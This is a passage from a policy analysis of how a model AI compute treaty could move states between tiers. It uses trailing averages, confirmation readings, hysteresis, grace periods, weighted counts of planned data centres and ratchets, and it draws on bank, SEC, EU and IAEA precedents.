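A trailing average is the mean of an indicator over a fixed period ending on the date of the reading. It smooths out errors and makes it harder to cheat on a reporting date. State C's firms use 650,000 H100-equivalents, 500,000 of them rented. If State C gave up the rented ones for a month before a count, a one-day count would show 150,000, but a 12-month average would still show about 608,000. American bank regulators proposed a similar change in 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), they would use four-quarter averages instead of single-date amounts to help decide which banks below the top two categories must follow the rules on trading risk.

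However, the average of a growing quantity is always below its latest value. Let x be the current stock, which doubles every d months, and let the treaty average it over W months. Adding up the stock over that period (the integral of an exponential curve) and dividing by W gives

average = x × (1 − 2^(−W/d)) / ((W/d) ln 2)

When the average finally reaches the line L, the stock itself is already above it by a factor of

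x / L = (W/d) ln 2 / (1 − 2^(−W/d))

The base-2 logarithm of this factor is the number of doublings since the stock crossed the line. Each doubling takes d months, so

delay = d × log₂[(W/d) ln 2 / (1 − 2^(−W/d))]

For State A, d is 7. With a 12-month average, the top of the fraction is 1.19 and the bottom is 0.695, so the stock is 1.7 times the line when the trigger fires. State A's stock takes 5.4 months to grow from the line to that level.

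| Length of average | Delay, doubling every 7 months | Indicator at the trigger | Delay, growing 5% a year | Indicator at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.16 times the line | 1.5 months | 1.01 times the line |
| 12 months | 5.4 months | 1.7 times | 6.0 months | 1.02 times |
| 36 months | 13.1 months | 3.7 times | 17.8 months | 1.07 times |

Long averages work well in development policy because incomes grow slowly. The UN averages national income per person over three years when it reviews the list of least developed countries. If a country's income grows 5% a year, the average reaches the line almost 18 months late, but by then the country is only about 7% past it. With the same three-year average in an AI treaty, the delay would be shorter, at 13 months, but State A would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the end.

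If a state's stock doubled only every nine months, in line with Epoch AI's figure for world chip sales, a 12-month average would cause a delay of 5.5 months and an overshoot of about 50%. Slower growth reduces how much a state can build during the delay but hardly changes the delay itself, which is always a little under half the averaging period.

Averages also respond slowly to sudden jumps. If a state with no chips opened a site with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, its 12-month average would take ten months to reach one million, and its three-month average would take two and a half.

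Lowering the line would offset the delay from averaging only for states that grow at the rate the drafters assumed. If the treaty compared the 12-month average with 585,000 instead of one million, State A would graduate on time, but a state that stayed at 600,000 for a decade would graduate too.

The treaty should also specify what happens when readings are missing. The American bank rules average the four most recent quarters, and the definition in CustomsMobile's *Definitions* has a separate rule for a bank that has not reported all four. Without such a rule, a state could postpone its graduation by failing to report.

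### Confirming a crossing

A confirmation period requires several consecutive readings beyond the line before the tier changes, which protects a state against a single mistaken reading. Suppose a state has 900,000 H100-equivalents and reports every month, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5%. Each reading has a 1.3% chance of being a million or more, so the chance of at least one such reading in a year is about 15%. The chance of two in a row that year is only about 0.2%.

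These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that each month's error is independent of the last. A wrong conversion factor for one type of chip would distort every reading in the same way, and repeating the count would not reveal it.

The cost of confirmation depends on how often the treaty body takes readings.

| Two consecutive readings | Delay after State A crosses the line | State A's stock by then |
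|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 to 2 months | 1.1 to 1.2 million |
| Quarterly | 3 to 6 months | 1.3 to 1.8 million |
| Annual | 12 to 24 months | 3.3 to 10.8 million |

Requiring two monthly readings would prevent most false alarms with little delay, but requiring two annual readings would delay graduation at least twice as long as a 12-month average does.

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 goes further and uses three annual readings. It imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest online platforms. To qualify as a gatekeeper, a company must, among other conditions, have an entrenched and durable position. The act presumes this if a service had at least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. A company can contest the presumption. Three years is a sensible period for testing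 whether a company's position lasts, but a dangerous AI model can do harm in less time.

### A lower line for leaving

Hysteresis means setting a lower line for leaving a tier than for entering it. A thermostat similarly turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small changes around 20 don't keep switching the boiler on and off.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses hysteresis to decide which public companies must file their reports faster and meet stricter audit rules. The test is a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Under the SEC's *Definitions* (2024), a company becomes a "large accelerated filer" at $700 million and stays one until its float falls below $560 million. For the smaller class of "accelerated filers", the entry line is $75 million and the exit line is $60 million. Companies with low revenue can leave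 by a separate test. In both classes, the exit line is 80% of the entry line. The Federal Register's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) records that the exit lines were raised from $500 million and $50 million.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing the gap with a single line of $2 billion for both entry and exit, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. A company would have to meet the line for two consecutive years, as Goodwin explains in *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), and *More Big News* (2026) adds that the SEC would average the share price over ten trading days. Averaging and confirmation would thus replace hysteresis. A ten-day average removes the effect of one odd day on the stock market with almost no delay.

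For an AI treaty, drafters could work out the gap from the measurement error. If a reading can be wrong by a fraction e in either direction, a state that enters with a reading of exactly L may have a true stock of only L / (1 + e). A later reading of the same stock could be lower still, by a factor of 1 − e. To make sure that error alone can't move the state back out, the exit line has to be

L × (1 − e) / (1 + e)

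With an error of 10%, the exit line for the upper tier would be about 818,000 H100-equivalents. The SEC's ratio of 80% would cover an error of 11%.

The right value of e varies with the type of chip. Epoch AI's 5th and 95th percentile estimates of quarterly sales are about 15% below and 18% above its central estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in early 2024, they are half and double the central estimate, and Epoch warns readers not to take its Huawei intervals too literally. If a treaty body had to rely on estimates as uncertain as those for Huawei, its exit line would be about a quarter of its entry line. Declarations that inspectors can check should be much more accurate.

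Only errors that change between readings can push a state back and forth between tiers. A constant overcount of 10% might put a state in the wrong tier, but it would keep the state there.

### When going back and forth is a real risk

State A's stock grows 35% a quarter. If readings can be off by 10%, they are ambiguous only while the true stock is between about 909,000 and 1,111,000, and State A passes through that range in two months. A quarter after crossing the line of 1 million, it has 1.35 million, and even the lowest plausible reading is 1.21 million. The treaty hardly needs hysteresis for a state growing this fast. A quantity that grew 5% a year would take more than four years to pass through the same range, long enough for 16 quarterly readings.

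Indicators based on shares are much more prone to repeated tier changes. A state that builds chips at the same pace as the rest of the world keeps the same share indefinitely. If that share and the line were both 5.8%, each reading would be a coin toss, and the state would change tier every two readings on average. Requiring two consecutive readings on the other side of the line before a change would raise that average to six readings, and requiring four would raise it to 30. With quarterly readings, the three averages would be six months, 18 months and seven and a half years.

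Growth in compute may also slow. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Capability scores have the same problem as shares, with larger errors. Even for the better-measured of the two leading Alibaba models, the lag was estimated at 6 to 12 months, an error of about three months either way. With that error, a state that entered the upper tier at a measured lag just under six months could truly be nine months behind and later show a lag of 12, so the exit line would have to be 12 months.

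For METR's time horizon, a safe gap between the entry and exit lines would be too wide to be useful. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and that METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. If readings varied by that factor in both directions, a tier with an entry line of 24 hours would need an exit line of about 4.5 hours. At the current pace of progress, the frontier takes almost nine months to go from 4.5 to 24 hours.

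Hysteresis can't prevent a false entry either. ErnestScribbler calculates that counting people's failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%. This change of method could therefore raise a model's horizon from 19 hours to more than 24 with no improvement in the model. After such a revision, the treaty should require new confirmed readings before moving anyone to another tier.

### Entering quickly and leaving slowly

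A state must both enter and exit a tier to move back and forth, so a treaty can prevent this by slowing exit alone and can keep entry fast. In two of the existing laws, much of the caution applies to exit.

The US Federal Reserve sorts large banks into categories with increasingly strict rules, with asset lines at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. Under eCFR's *Categorization of banking organizations*, a bank enters a category when its average assets over four quarters reach the line, but leaves only when its assets have been below the line in each of the four most recent quarters. (Other measures, such as cross-border activity, can put a bank in a higher category or keep it there.) A bank with $90 billion, $95 billion, $105 billion and $115 billion in successive quarters averages about $101 billion and enters the lowest category. If it later reports $98 billion, $99 billion, $97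 billion and $101 billion, its average is below the line, but it stays in the category because its assets were above the line in the last quarter.

These lines may soon change. The Fed plans to let banks grow larger before the tougher standards apply, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). On 1 December, the Fed was still considering a rule to index its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

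The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Services calculate that number as an average over the past six months, and the European Commission expects them to update it at least every six months. The extra duties apply only after the Commission designates a service. The Commission revokes the designation if the service stays under 45 million for a full year.

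An AI treaty could get the same effect by using the highest monthly reading of the past year instead of the average. A state would then enter the upper tier as soon as it crossed the line and could leave only after 12 months below it. State C would gain nothing by giving up its leases for a month before a count. But a single false reading would keep a state in the upper tier for a year, so the treaty should count a high reading only if the next month's reading confirms it. If the parties decide to let states leave the upper tier at all, this rule with an exit line of around 800,000 would make accidental exits very unlikely.

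### Existing timetables at State A's pace

None of these laws was written for a quantity that doubles every seven months. The last column below applies each timetable to State A, treating its compute stock as the number of users, the assets or the share value that the law measures. The results are ranges because State A could cross the threshold at any point between two readings. They leave out the time officials need to make a decision.

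| Law | Entry | Exit | Time to comply | State A's stock when duties bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Six-month average, updated every six months | Below the line for a full year | 4 months from designation | 2.0 to 3.6 times the line |
| Digital Markets Act | Above the line in each of three financial years | Commission review at least every three years | 6 months from designation | 20 to 64 times |
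| Federal Reserve, new entrants | Four-quarter average, calculated quarterly | Below the line in each of four quarters | Start of the fifth quarter after crossing | 4.9 to 6.5 times |
| SEC, current rule | Value on one day a year, applied six months later | Below 80% of the entry line on that day | None | 1.8 to 5.9 times |

Even the SEC's rule, which gives the fastest result, lets State A's stock grow by 80%. The rule has no averaging or grace period, but it tests companies only once a year, so a company that crosses the line the day after the test waits almost 18 months for its new status. For a fast-growing indicator, frequent readings matter more than almost any other part of the timetable.

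### A separate grace period for each duty

A grace period is the time between reclassification and when the new obligations take effect. States need one because they can't write laws or prepare for inspectors immediately. But State A's stock grows by a factor of 3.3 in 12 months. If the treaty combined a 36-month average with a 12-month grace period, the obligations would take effect 25 months after the crossing, when State A had about 12 million H100-equivalents. With a three-month average and a six-month grace period, State A would have 2.1 million when they took effect.

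A single grace period has to be long enough for the duty that takes longest to meet, which delays all the others. The Federal Reserve partly avoids this by setting different periods. Under eCFR's *Applicability*, a bank that reaches $100 billion for the first time has until the first day of the fifth quarter afterwards to meet the rules on risk management and liquidity. A bank that moves between categories has only until the second quarter, presumably because it already has most of the staff and systems. The longest periods are for changes in corporate structure. Some foreign banks have until the ninth quarter to place their American subsidiaries under a US holding company, according to eCFR.

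The model treaty could draw similar distinctions. A state that moves up from the middle tier already licenses large training runs, so its only new duty is to admit inspectors. A state that jumps from the basic tier to the upper one, perhaps because of one huge data centre, must also set up a licensing system. The periods below are a reasonable starting point for such a state.

| Duty | Latest start after reclassification | Preparation needed |
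|---|---|---|
| Monthly chip reports and preserved usage logs | Immediately | Little, since basic-tier states already report large data centres |
| Advance notice of large training runs | 30 days | A government order to developers |
| First inspections of the largest sites | 3 months | A standard agreement on access and secrecy |
| Licensing of large training runs | 6 to 12 months | A law, a regulator and trained staff |
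| Routine inspections of all large sites | 12 months | Permanent arrangements for inspectors, with rules for each site |

Arms control treaties also require information long before full inspection arrangements must be in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to submit its first declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a state 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring its inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency into force. State A's stock would grow almost sixfold in those 18 months.

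States can also miss such deadlines. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its inspection agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. An AI treaty should therefore include a standard inspection agreement as an annex, which would apply automatically to any state that had not negotiated its own by the deadline.

A state could do much of the slow work before it nears the threshold. The treaty could require every party to pass a licensing law when it joins, with a clause that activates the law on graduation. The legislature then could not delay the licensing duty after the state graduates, although the state would still need time to staff a regulator. A trigger that counted data centres under construction would give governments more warning.

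### Duties during the wait

Grace periods also give companies good reason to rush training runs through before the deadline, much as Chinese firms reportedly hurried to reserve foreign chips ahead of new US rules. With one million H100s at 40% of their rated speed, a state's developers could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, so a one-year grace period would allow at least a dozen such runs without a licence.

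Interim duties can limit what happens during the grace period. The most useful would be a temporary ban on training runs above a fixed size until the state's licensing office opens. The ban would also discourage delay, since a government that was slow to set up the office would hold back its own companies. It should cover only the largest runs, because freezing all serious AI development for a year would give states close to graduating a much stronger motive to hide chips.

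The remaining interim duties would mostly preserve evidence. Owners would keep logs of who used their chips and give notice before moving large numbers of them, so that inspectors arriving a few months later could reconstruct what had happened. Those logs are of little use if the owner can alter them, so the first inspection should come early, even if it covers only one or two sites.

A treaty also needs a rule for states that fall back below the line during the grace period. American bank regulators tolerate some temporary lapses under the simplified capital test that small banks can choose. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* describes an April 2026 rule that gives a bank four quarters instead of two if it temporarily falls out of compliance. An AI treaty could similarly cancel the remaining steps if a state's stock dropped below the exit line before they took effect. But the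 interim duties should continue for a full year, because otherwise a state could build up its stock for one large training run and then sell the chips.

### Staged entry that ends early

Staged entry introduces obligations one after another. The Digital Markets Act has a version of this for companies that don't yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably gain one soon. The Commission can designate them early and impose only some of the obligations.

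The SEC lets an "emerging growth company" disclose less for about five years after its first public sale of shares. The status ends sooner if annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if the company issues more than $1 billion of ordinary debt in three years, or if it becomes a large accelerated filer. The law professor Georgiev (2026) describes this status as a temporary on-ramp. In a letter to the SEC, he objected that its latest proposal would make limited disclosure the default for about 81% of the American companies the agency had analysed, with no time limit while they stayed below the new threshold.

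Ending the lighter treatment at whichever limit comes first would suit an AI treaty. Each grace period could end on its scheduled date or, if earlier, when the state's stock reached twice the entry line. A state whose stock grew 20% a year would get its full 12 months. State A would reach two million H100-equivalents seven months after crossing the line, and the remaining duties would bind once two monthly readings confirmed it, by which time its stock would be 2.2 to 2.4 million. Without the early end, the same two-reading trigger and a 12-month grace period would let State A reach 3.6 to 4 million before those duties applied.

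## Counting capacity under construction or on order

All the timetables so far start when a state's chips are already running. A forward-looking trigger also counts capacity under construction or on order, which gives governments and inspectors time to prepare. It is most useful when one project could take a state over the line. Averaging would delay that state's graduation until months after the site opened, but construction gives much earlier warning. The gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so more and more single projects will exceed the upper tier's line.

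### From announcement to operation

The times and risks below are rough judgements for large American sites. The order of the stages can vary, since builders often buy transformers before they have every permit.

| Stage | Usual time until the chips run | Risk that the site never opens | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2 to more than 4 years | High | Press releases and statements to investors |
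| Permit | 1 to 3 years | Moderate, higher with local opposition | Planning and air-quality filings, public hearings |
| Power contract | 1 to 3 years, longer where the grid is full | About a quarter to a third | Utility reports, often without the customer's name |
| Chip order | A few months to a year | Unknown | Very little |
| Delivery | Up to about 5 months | Low | Customs records, cooling equipment in satellite images |
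| Operation | None | None | Power use and waste heat |

Announcing a data centre costs almost nothing. SynMax, a firm that sells satellite monitoring, counted nearly 600 projects with over 30 gigawatts (GW) of capacity due to open in 2026 (*Data Center Construction Trends*, 2026). By April, only about 200 projects with 10 GW looked likely to open that year. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a planned 5 GW campus called Data City, whose developer promised the first 300 megawatts in 2026. The developer's website has little except a contact button, and satellite images show no building work.

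Analysts disagree about how many of the 2026 projects will be delayed. Latitude Media reports that the data firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the year's large sites to open late, though it had recorded only nine cancellations. Knuhtsen and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells its own forecasts, reply that Sightline probably tracks big, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be late. Their 2026 forecast for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves in North America changed by only about 1% in six months. Both firms find newer developers less reliable. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of land, a power supply and approved permits. A treaty could use the same test and give no weight to projects that fail it.

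Even an advanced project can miss its date by years. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to be ready in 2029, because the gas pipeline for its power supply faces a full federal review.

Power contracts are informative when they cost money to sign. Developers had asked AEP Ohio, a utility, for 30 GW, but signed new contracts for only 5.6 GW after regulators required proof of finances, study fees and exit charges, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* In testimony to Georgia's utility regulator, the consultancy LEI assumed that 25% of new data-centre demand would drop out through 2027 and 37% after that.

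Chip orders would be the best early evidence of computing capacity, but buyers and manufacturers rarely publish them by site. Orders would also help detect upgrades that involve no construction. An owner who replaced A100s with B200s could nearly triple a hall's 16-bit capacity with the same power for the chips, and satellite images would not show the change.

Outsiders can track the last months of a new site's construction fairly well. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. In September 2025, an executive announced that delivery was imminent at a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, but SemiAnalysis's images from mid-December showed that workers had still not finished installing the cooling units for half of the first building.

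Size is harder to judge than timing. Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity differ from other evidence by a factor of up to 1.5, so a site with an estimated one million H100-equivalents could have as few as 670,000 or as many as 1.5 million. Epoch AI's explorer covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so a treaty would still need declarations.

### A weighted count

A treaty body could add planned capacity to a state's current stock, weighted by its chance of arriving within a fixed horizon:

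F = S + Σ (P × q × C)

Here F is the forward-looking stock, S is the stock in operation, and the sum covers every planned site. C is a site's planned capacity, P is the chance that the site opens within the horizon, and q is the share of its capacity that would be running by the end of the horizon if it opened. ESIG's *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025), from an association of power-system engineers, recommends similar weights for electricity planning. It also accounts for how heavily a site uses its power, which doesn't matter here because idle chips are still part of a state's stock.

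Suppose the treaty uses a 12-month horizon, and State A has 400,000 H100-equivalents in operation and four planned sites. The weights are invented, but *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, which means few sites where construction has not started could open in time.

| Planned site | Planned capacity | Chance of opening | Share running | Added to F |
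|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building finished, chips arriving | 400,000 | 95% | 100% | 380,000 |
| Under construction, power contract signed | 800,000 | 75% | 80% | 480,000 |
| Permits approved, no construction | 500,000 | 10% | 50% | 25,000 |
| Announced only | 2,000,000 | 1% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Total | 3,700,000 | | | 895,000 |

State A's forward-looking stock is 1,295,000, close to what it would have in a year at its current rate of growth. Without the weights, the total would be 4.1 million, almost half of it capacity announced in a press release.

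The formula gives an average, which can mislead when one site accounts for most of the total. A state with no chips and an 80% chance of opening a 1.2-million-chip site in time would score 960,000, which is below the line, although it would very probably cross it. A state with no chips and a 50% chance of opening a 2.2-million-chip site would score 1.1 million, which is above the line, although it is equally likely to end the year with no chips.

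The chance of crossing the line is a better measure. State A will cross if the 800,000 site opens, if the 400,000 and 500,000 sites both open, or if the announced site opens. The chance that none of this happens is 0.25 × 0.905 × 0.99, or about 22%, so A has a 78% chance of crossing within the year. This assumes that the delays are independent, but a shortage of transformers could hold up every site at once.

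If officials estimated each site's chance of opening separately, states would argue over every one. The treaty should instead set a weight for each stage and correct the weights as sites open or fail. Texas has begun to do this. Its grid operator, ERCOT, found that large electricity users due to connect in 2022–2024 were about 220 days late on average, and that data centres reached about half the power they had requested. According to RMI, ERCOT therefore moved contracted projects' start dates back by 180 days in its 2025 forecast and counted half of their requested power.

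### Double counting, inflated plans and split orders

Developers often apply for power in several places and build in only one. Fortune (2025) reports that Texas lawmakers and PJM, which runs the mid-Atlantic grid, have found this. If the developer of State A's 800,000 site also applied for two alternative sites, and the treaty body gave all three the same weights, A's forward-looking stock would rise from 1.3 million to almost 2.3 million. If the treaty body knew the three were alternatives, it could give each a 25% chance, so that together they count as one site. ESIG finds that developers don't generally tell utilities about alternative sites, so the treaty would have to require disclosure. When the alternatives are in different countries, only an international body could match them.

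A treaty can also count the same capacity twice if it includes both a planned site and the chips on order for it. Chip orders should count separately only if the buyer has not assigned them to a declared site.

Texas shows how inflated plans can become. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) started from a projected peak of about 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. ERCOT proposed using a list of projects that met set criteria instead, but about 205 GW of large projects still qualified that July on the basis of existing studies (ERCOT, 2026). At one gigawatt per million H100-equivalents, 205 GW would power 205 million of them, or 205 times the upper tier's threshold. In August the governor ordered checks on every data-centre project before it advanced. ERCOT warned in its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation*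 (2026) that these checks would delay the final classification of projects and the forecast that depended on it. ERCOT aims to finish them by December (Walton, 2026). A trigger that needed this kind of review for each project would hardly be automatic.

Companies inflate plans to attract investors, but a government near a treaty threshold could gain by letting them split their projects. If states had to report only planned sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, a developer could divide a site of 500,000 into six projects, and none would have to be reported.

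In one example from air-quality rules, the applicant for Oracle's New Mexico campus sought permits for two gas power plants with limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the 250 tons at which a plant counts as a major source. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and Oracle withdrew the applications in April 2026. An AI treaty should count projects together if they share an owner, a main customer or a power connection.

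### Nuclear rules that apply from the decision to build

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities under safeguards agreements with states. The detailed rules are in technical annexes called subsidiary arrangements, which include Code 3.1, the rule on when a state must report a new facility. The 1976 version normally required a report at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, which left the IAEA too little time to plan its inspections (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). Since the early 1990s, the modified code has required states to provide design information as soon as they decide to build a facility or authorise its construction, and to add detail as the design develops.

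Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, when its pilot enrichment plant at Natanz was nearly complete. In March 2007 it announced that it would return to the 180-day rule. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that Iran could not change the arrangements alone. But the safeguards agreement required information only "as early as possible", and the IAEA had accepted for about two decades that the old rule met that standard. The adviser therefore found it difficult to call Iran's return to the old rule a breach of the agreement itself. Even a finding of non-compliance did not oblige the agency's board to take any particular action. In September 2009, Iran disclosed another enrichment plant under construction near Qom.

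Iran later agreed to apply the modified code under the 2015 nuclear deal, but stopped in February 2021. It called the code one of several voluntary measures that it could drop after the United States left the deal, according to a statement carried by IRNA (2024), Iran's state news agency. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) rejects this claim and reports that the agency had received no early design information for any of Iran's publicly announced new reactors.

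An AI treaty should therefore put the duty to report planned sites in its main text, where no government can treat it as optional. It should also fix the penalty in advance, for example by counting any undeclared site at its full planned capacity as soon as inspectors find it. The trigger for reporting should be more precise than a "decision to build", because private companies decide on most AI data centres and commit to them in steps. The trigger could be the first permit application, power contract or order for major electrical equipment. Governments would need laws requiring companies to tell them when this happens.

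A second nuclear rule goes beyond reporting and changes a state's obligations. Under a small quantities protocol, a state with very little nuclear material is exempt from most of the detailed inspection procedures. The original version let a state keep this exemption while building a reactor, as long as the reactor contained no nuclear material. Saudi Arabia had such a protocol while building its first research reactor, and announced only in 2023 that it would give up the protocol.

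The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that the protocol was a weakness in the inspection system. Under the revised text in the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), the exemption ends as soon as the state decides to build a facility or exceeds the limits on material. The state must notify the agency of the decision immediately. No vote is needed, which makes this a close precedent for forward-looking graduation. However, because each state had to agree to the new version, more than 60 still had the old one in force in March 2009.

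A nuclear facility is a much clearer trigger than an AI data centre. Any reactor ends the exemption, whereas a state with ten small data centres may never come near the upper tier.

### Advance notice in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies the same idea to single training runs. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the compute threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The reason given in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that developers plan training carefully and allocate the computing power in advance.

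Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s at 40% of their rated speed. The run takes 87 days and passes the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 29. If the duty began only then, notice could arrive as late as day 43. Because the developer knows the plan before the run starts, the deadline is day 14 or earlier. A treaty could require notice of a planned data centre in the same way, though a data centre's builder has far less control over the timetable than a model's developer does.

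### What an early trigger should require

The main objection to forward-looking triggers is that they penalise developers for capacity they have only planned. If planning a site triggered licensing duties that delayed its opening, developers would have a strong reason to build elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is over 5% of its value and more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it.

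Early triggers could also make companies more secretive. Latitude Media reports that Amazon, Meta and the developers of the Stargate project already don't share their timelines. If a public announcement could bring foreign inspectors, more companies would do the same. A treaty could reduce this problem by counting permits and power contracts, which a company needs to build a large site, instead of announcements. It could also reward disclosure by counting hidden sites in full and declared sites only at their normal weight.

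Some of the capacity will never be built or delivered. Georgia Power's expected additions of large electricity users fell by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025 as projects dropped out, according to E3 (2025), an energy consultancy. At the model treaty's ratio, that is six times the upper tier's threshold. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that the Stargate group halted planned data centres in Britain and Norway. A state that had already admitted inspectors because of a project that was later halted would have good reason to complain.

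These objections are much weaker if an early trigger imposes only notification. A state that reports a planned site loses little if the project fails, and the treaty body can remove the site from the count. But notification alone won't get a licensing office ready. The treaty could therefore also require a state to start recruiting staff and arranging access for inspectors once its chance of crossing the threshold within 12 months exceeded 50%. The heavier duties would still not apply until its measured stock crossed the threshold.

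State A has a 78% chance of crossing, so it would start preparing now, about nine months before it expects to cross. A licensing office that takes 6 to 12 months to set up would then open at most three months after A crosses. A would have a 22% chance of paying for an office it didn't yet need, but that matters much less than a year of unlicensed training runs.

The early trigger would work less well for State C, which could gain capacity within days by renting chips that are already running. Where C's firms have signed leases for sites still under construction, the treaty could add their share of the planned capacity to C's total by use, applying the same weights. For other leases, it would have to rely on frequent readings.

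## Moving a state back to a lighter tier

A state in the upper tier may later fall back below the entry line. A treaty could return it to lighter obligations or use a ratchet, under which states move up but never down. An exit line at about 80% of the entry line and a 12-month wait would prevent accidental exits, but drafters still have to decide whether a state that really has fallen below the line should leave the tier.

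### Why a reading falls

Chips wear out slowly. If 5% of a state's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, a stock of one million would take more than four years to shrink to 800,000. Owners can shrink the stock much faster by selling chips abroad, but if a firm sells its chips to a foreign data-centre company and rents them back, the number of chips in the state falls while the number its firms use stays the same.

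State B's total depends on its foreign tenants. If they left and took their chips, B's count by location would fall from 1,200,000 to about 60,000, although its own developers would be no weaker. If they ended their leases but the chips stayed, the count by location wouldn't change, and local firms could rent the idle chips, which might make B a more serious AI power.

A state's standing on relative measures can fall even if nothing changes inside the state. A state whose stock stays constant loses world share as other countries build. If State C's developers stopped improving their model, C's frontier lag would grow from three months to twelve in nine months. C could then meet a 12-month exit line with a model as capable as before.

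Sometimes a reading changes only because statisticians revise it. *Who moves up and why?*, from the Mexican university UDLAP, reports that revised population estimates helped move Togo into a higher income group when the World Bank updated its groups in 2026, although the revision made nobody there richer. Similarly, a lower conversion factor for one type of chip could take a state below the threshold even if no chips left the country.

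A real loss of chips is a good reason to lighten the duties that concern chips. Growth in the world total is a reason to adjust votes or budget shares, but not to remove inspectors. A state that entered the heavier tier because of a counting error should leave as soon as inspectors confirm the correction. It never crossed the threshold, so it should not have to spend 12 months below it first.

### The argument for a ratchet

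The case for never moving a state back has four premises:

1. A state in the upper tier has enough chips to train and run advanced models.
2. Its developers use them to train such models, find better algorithms and gain experience.
3. The models, algorithms and experience remain after the chips have gone.
4. What remains is dangerous enough to justify the same duties as before.

Hosting chips doesn't always build local capability. In State B, for example, foreign firms do nearly all the work. The case that capability persists is much stronger for a state whose own developers use the chips. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are easy to keep because they are just a file. A trillion weights stored as 8-bit numbers take up about a terabyte, which fits on one hard drive, and 16 H100s have enough memory to run the model. Algorithms are even easier to keep. Expertise is less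 durable, because engineers can follow the chips abroad.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. A state that fell from one million H100-equivalents to 100,000 could run only about a tenth as many copies of its models, and inspecting its empty halls would achieve nothing. But it could still perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, which is more than it took to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. If the middle tier's threshold were below 100,000, however, the state would still have to license a run of that size after moving down.

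### Objections to permanent status

Knowledge becomes outdated quickly while the frontier is advancing. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the leading models' horizon would grow about a hundredfold in two years. A state with only its old models would then have little that others lacked. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, two-year-old methods would need 36 times as much computation as current ones for the same result.

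However, as a state's models age, its lead over others shrinks more than the harm they can do. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon will still be able to in two years, though defences may have improved. If a treaty slowed the leading developers, old models would also stay near the frontier for longer, which would strengthen the argument for a ratchet.

Permanent status would also discourage states from joining. Turkey stayed out of the climate convention for years rather than accept a listing it thought too strict. Under a ratchet, State B would have to accept foreign inspectors permanently because of tenants who might leave in three years. If it had already joined, its only way out of the upper tier would be to withdraw from the treaty. A ratchet would also give a state no reward for getting rid of chips.

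Mistaken graduations also accumulate. Suppose a state stays at 900,000 and has a 15% chance each year of a false reading above the line. If one reading were enough to graduate it and nobody could reverse the decision, it would have about an 80% chance of being in the wrong tier after ten years. Requiring two such readings in a row would cut that to about 17%. Even a treaty with a ratchet needs a way to reverse a mistaken graduation.

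### Reversing one obligation at a time

A treaty could lift a state's duties separately, keeping each one for as long as the reason for it remains. The table adds a duty to protect weights from theft, which the model treaty lacks but a real one would probably need.

| Duty | Reason for it | When it shrinks or ends |
|---|---|---|
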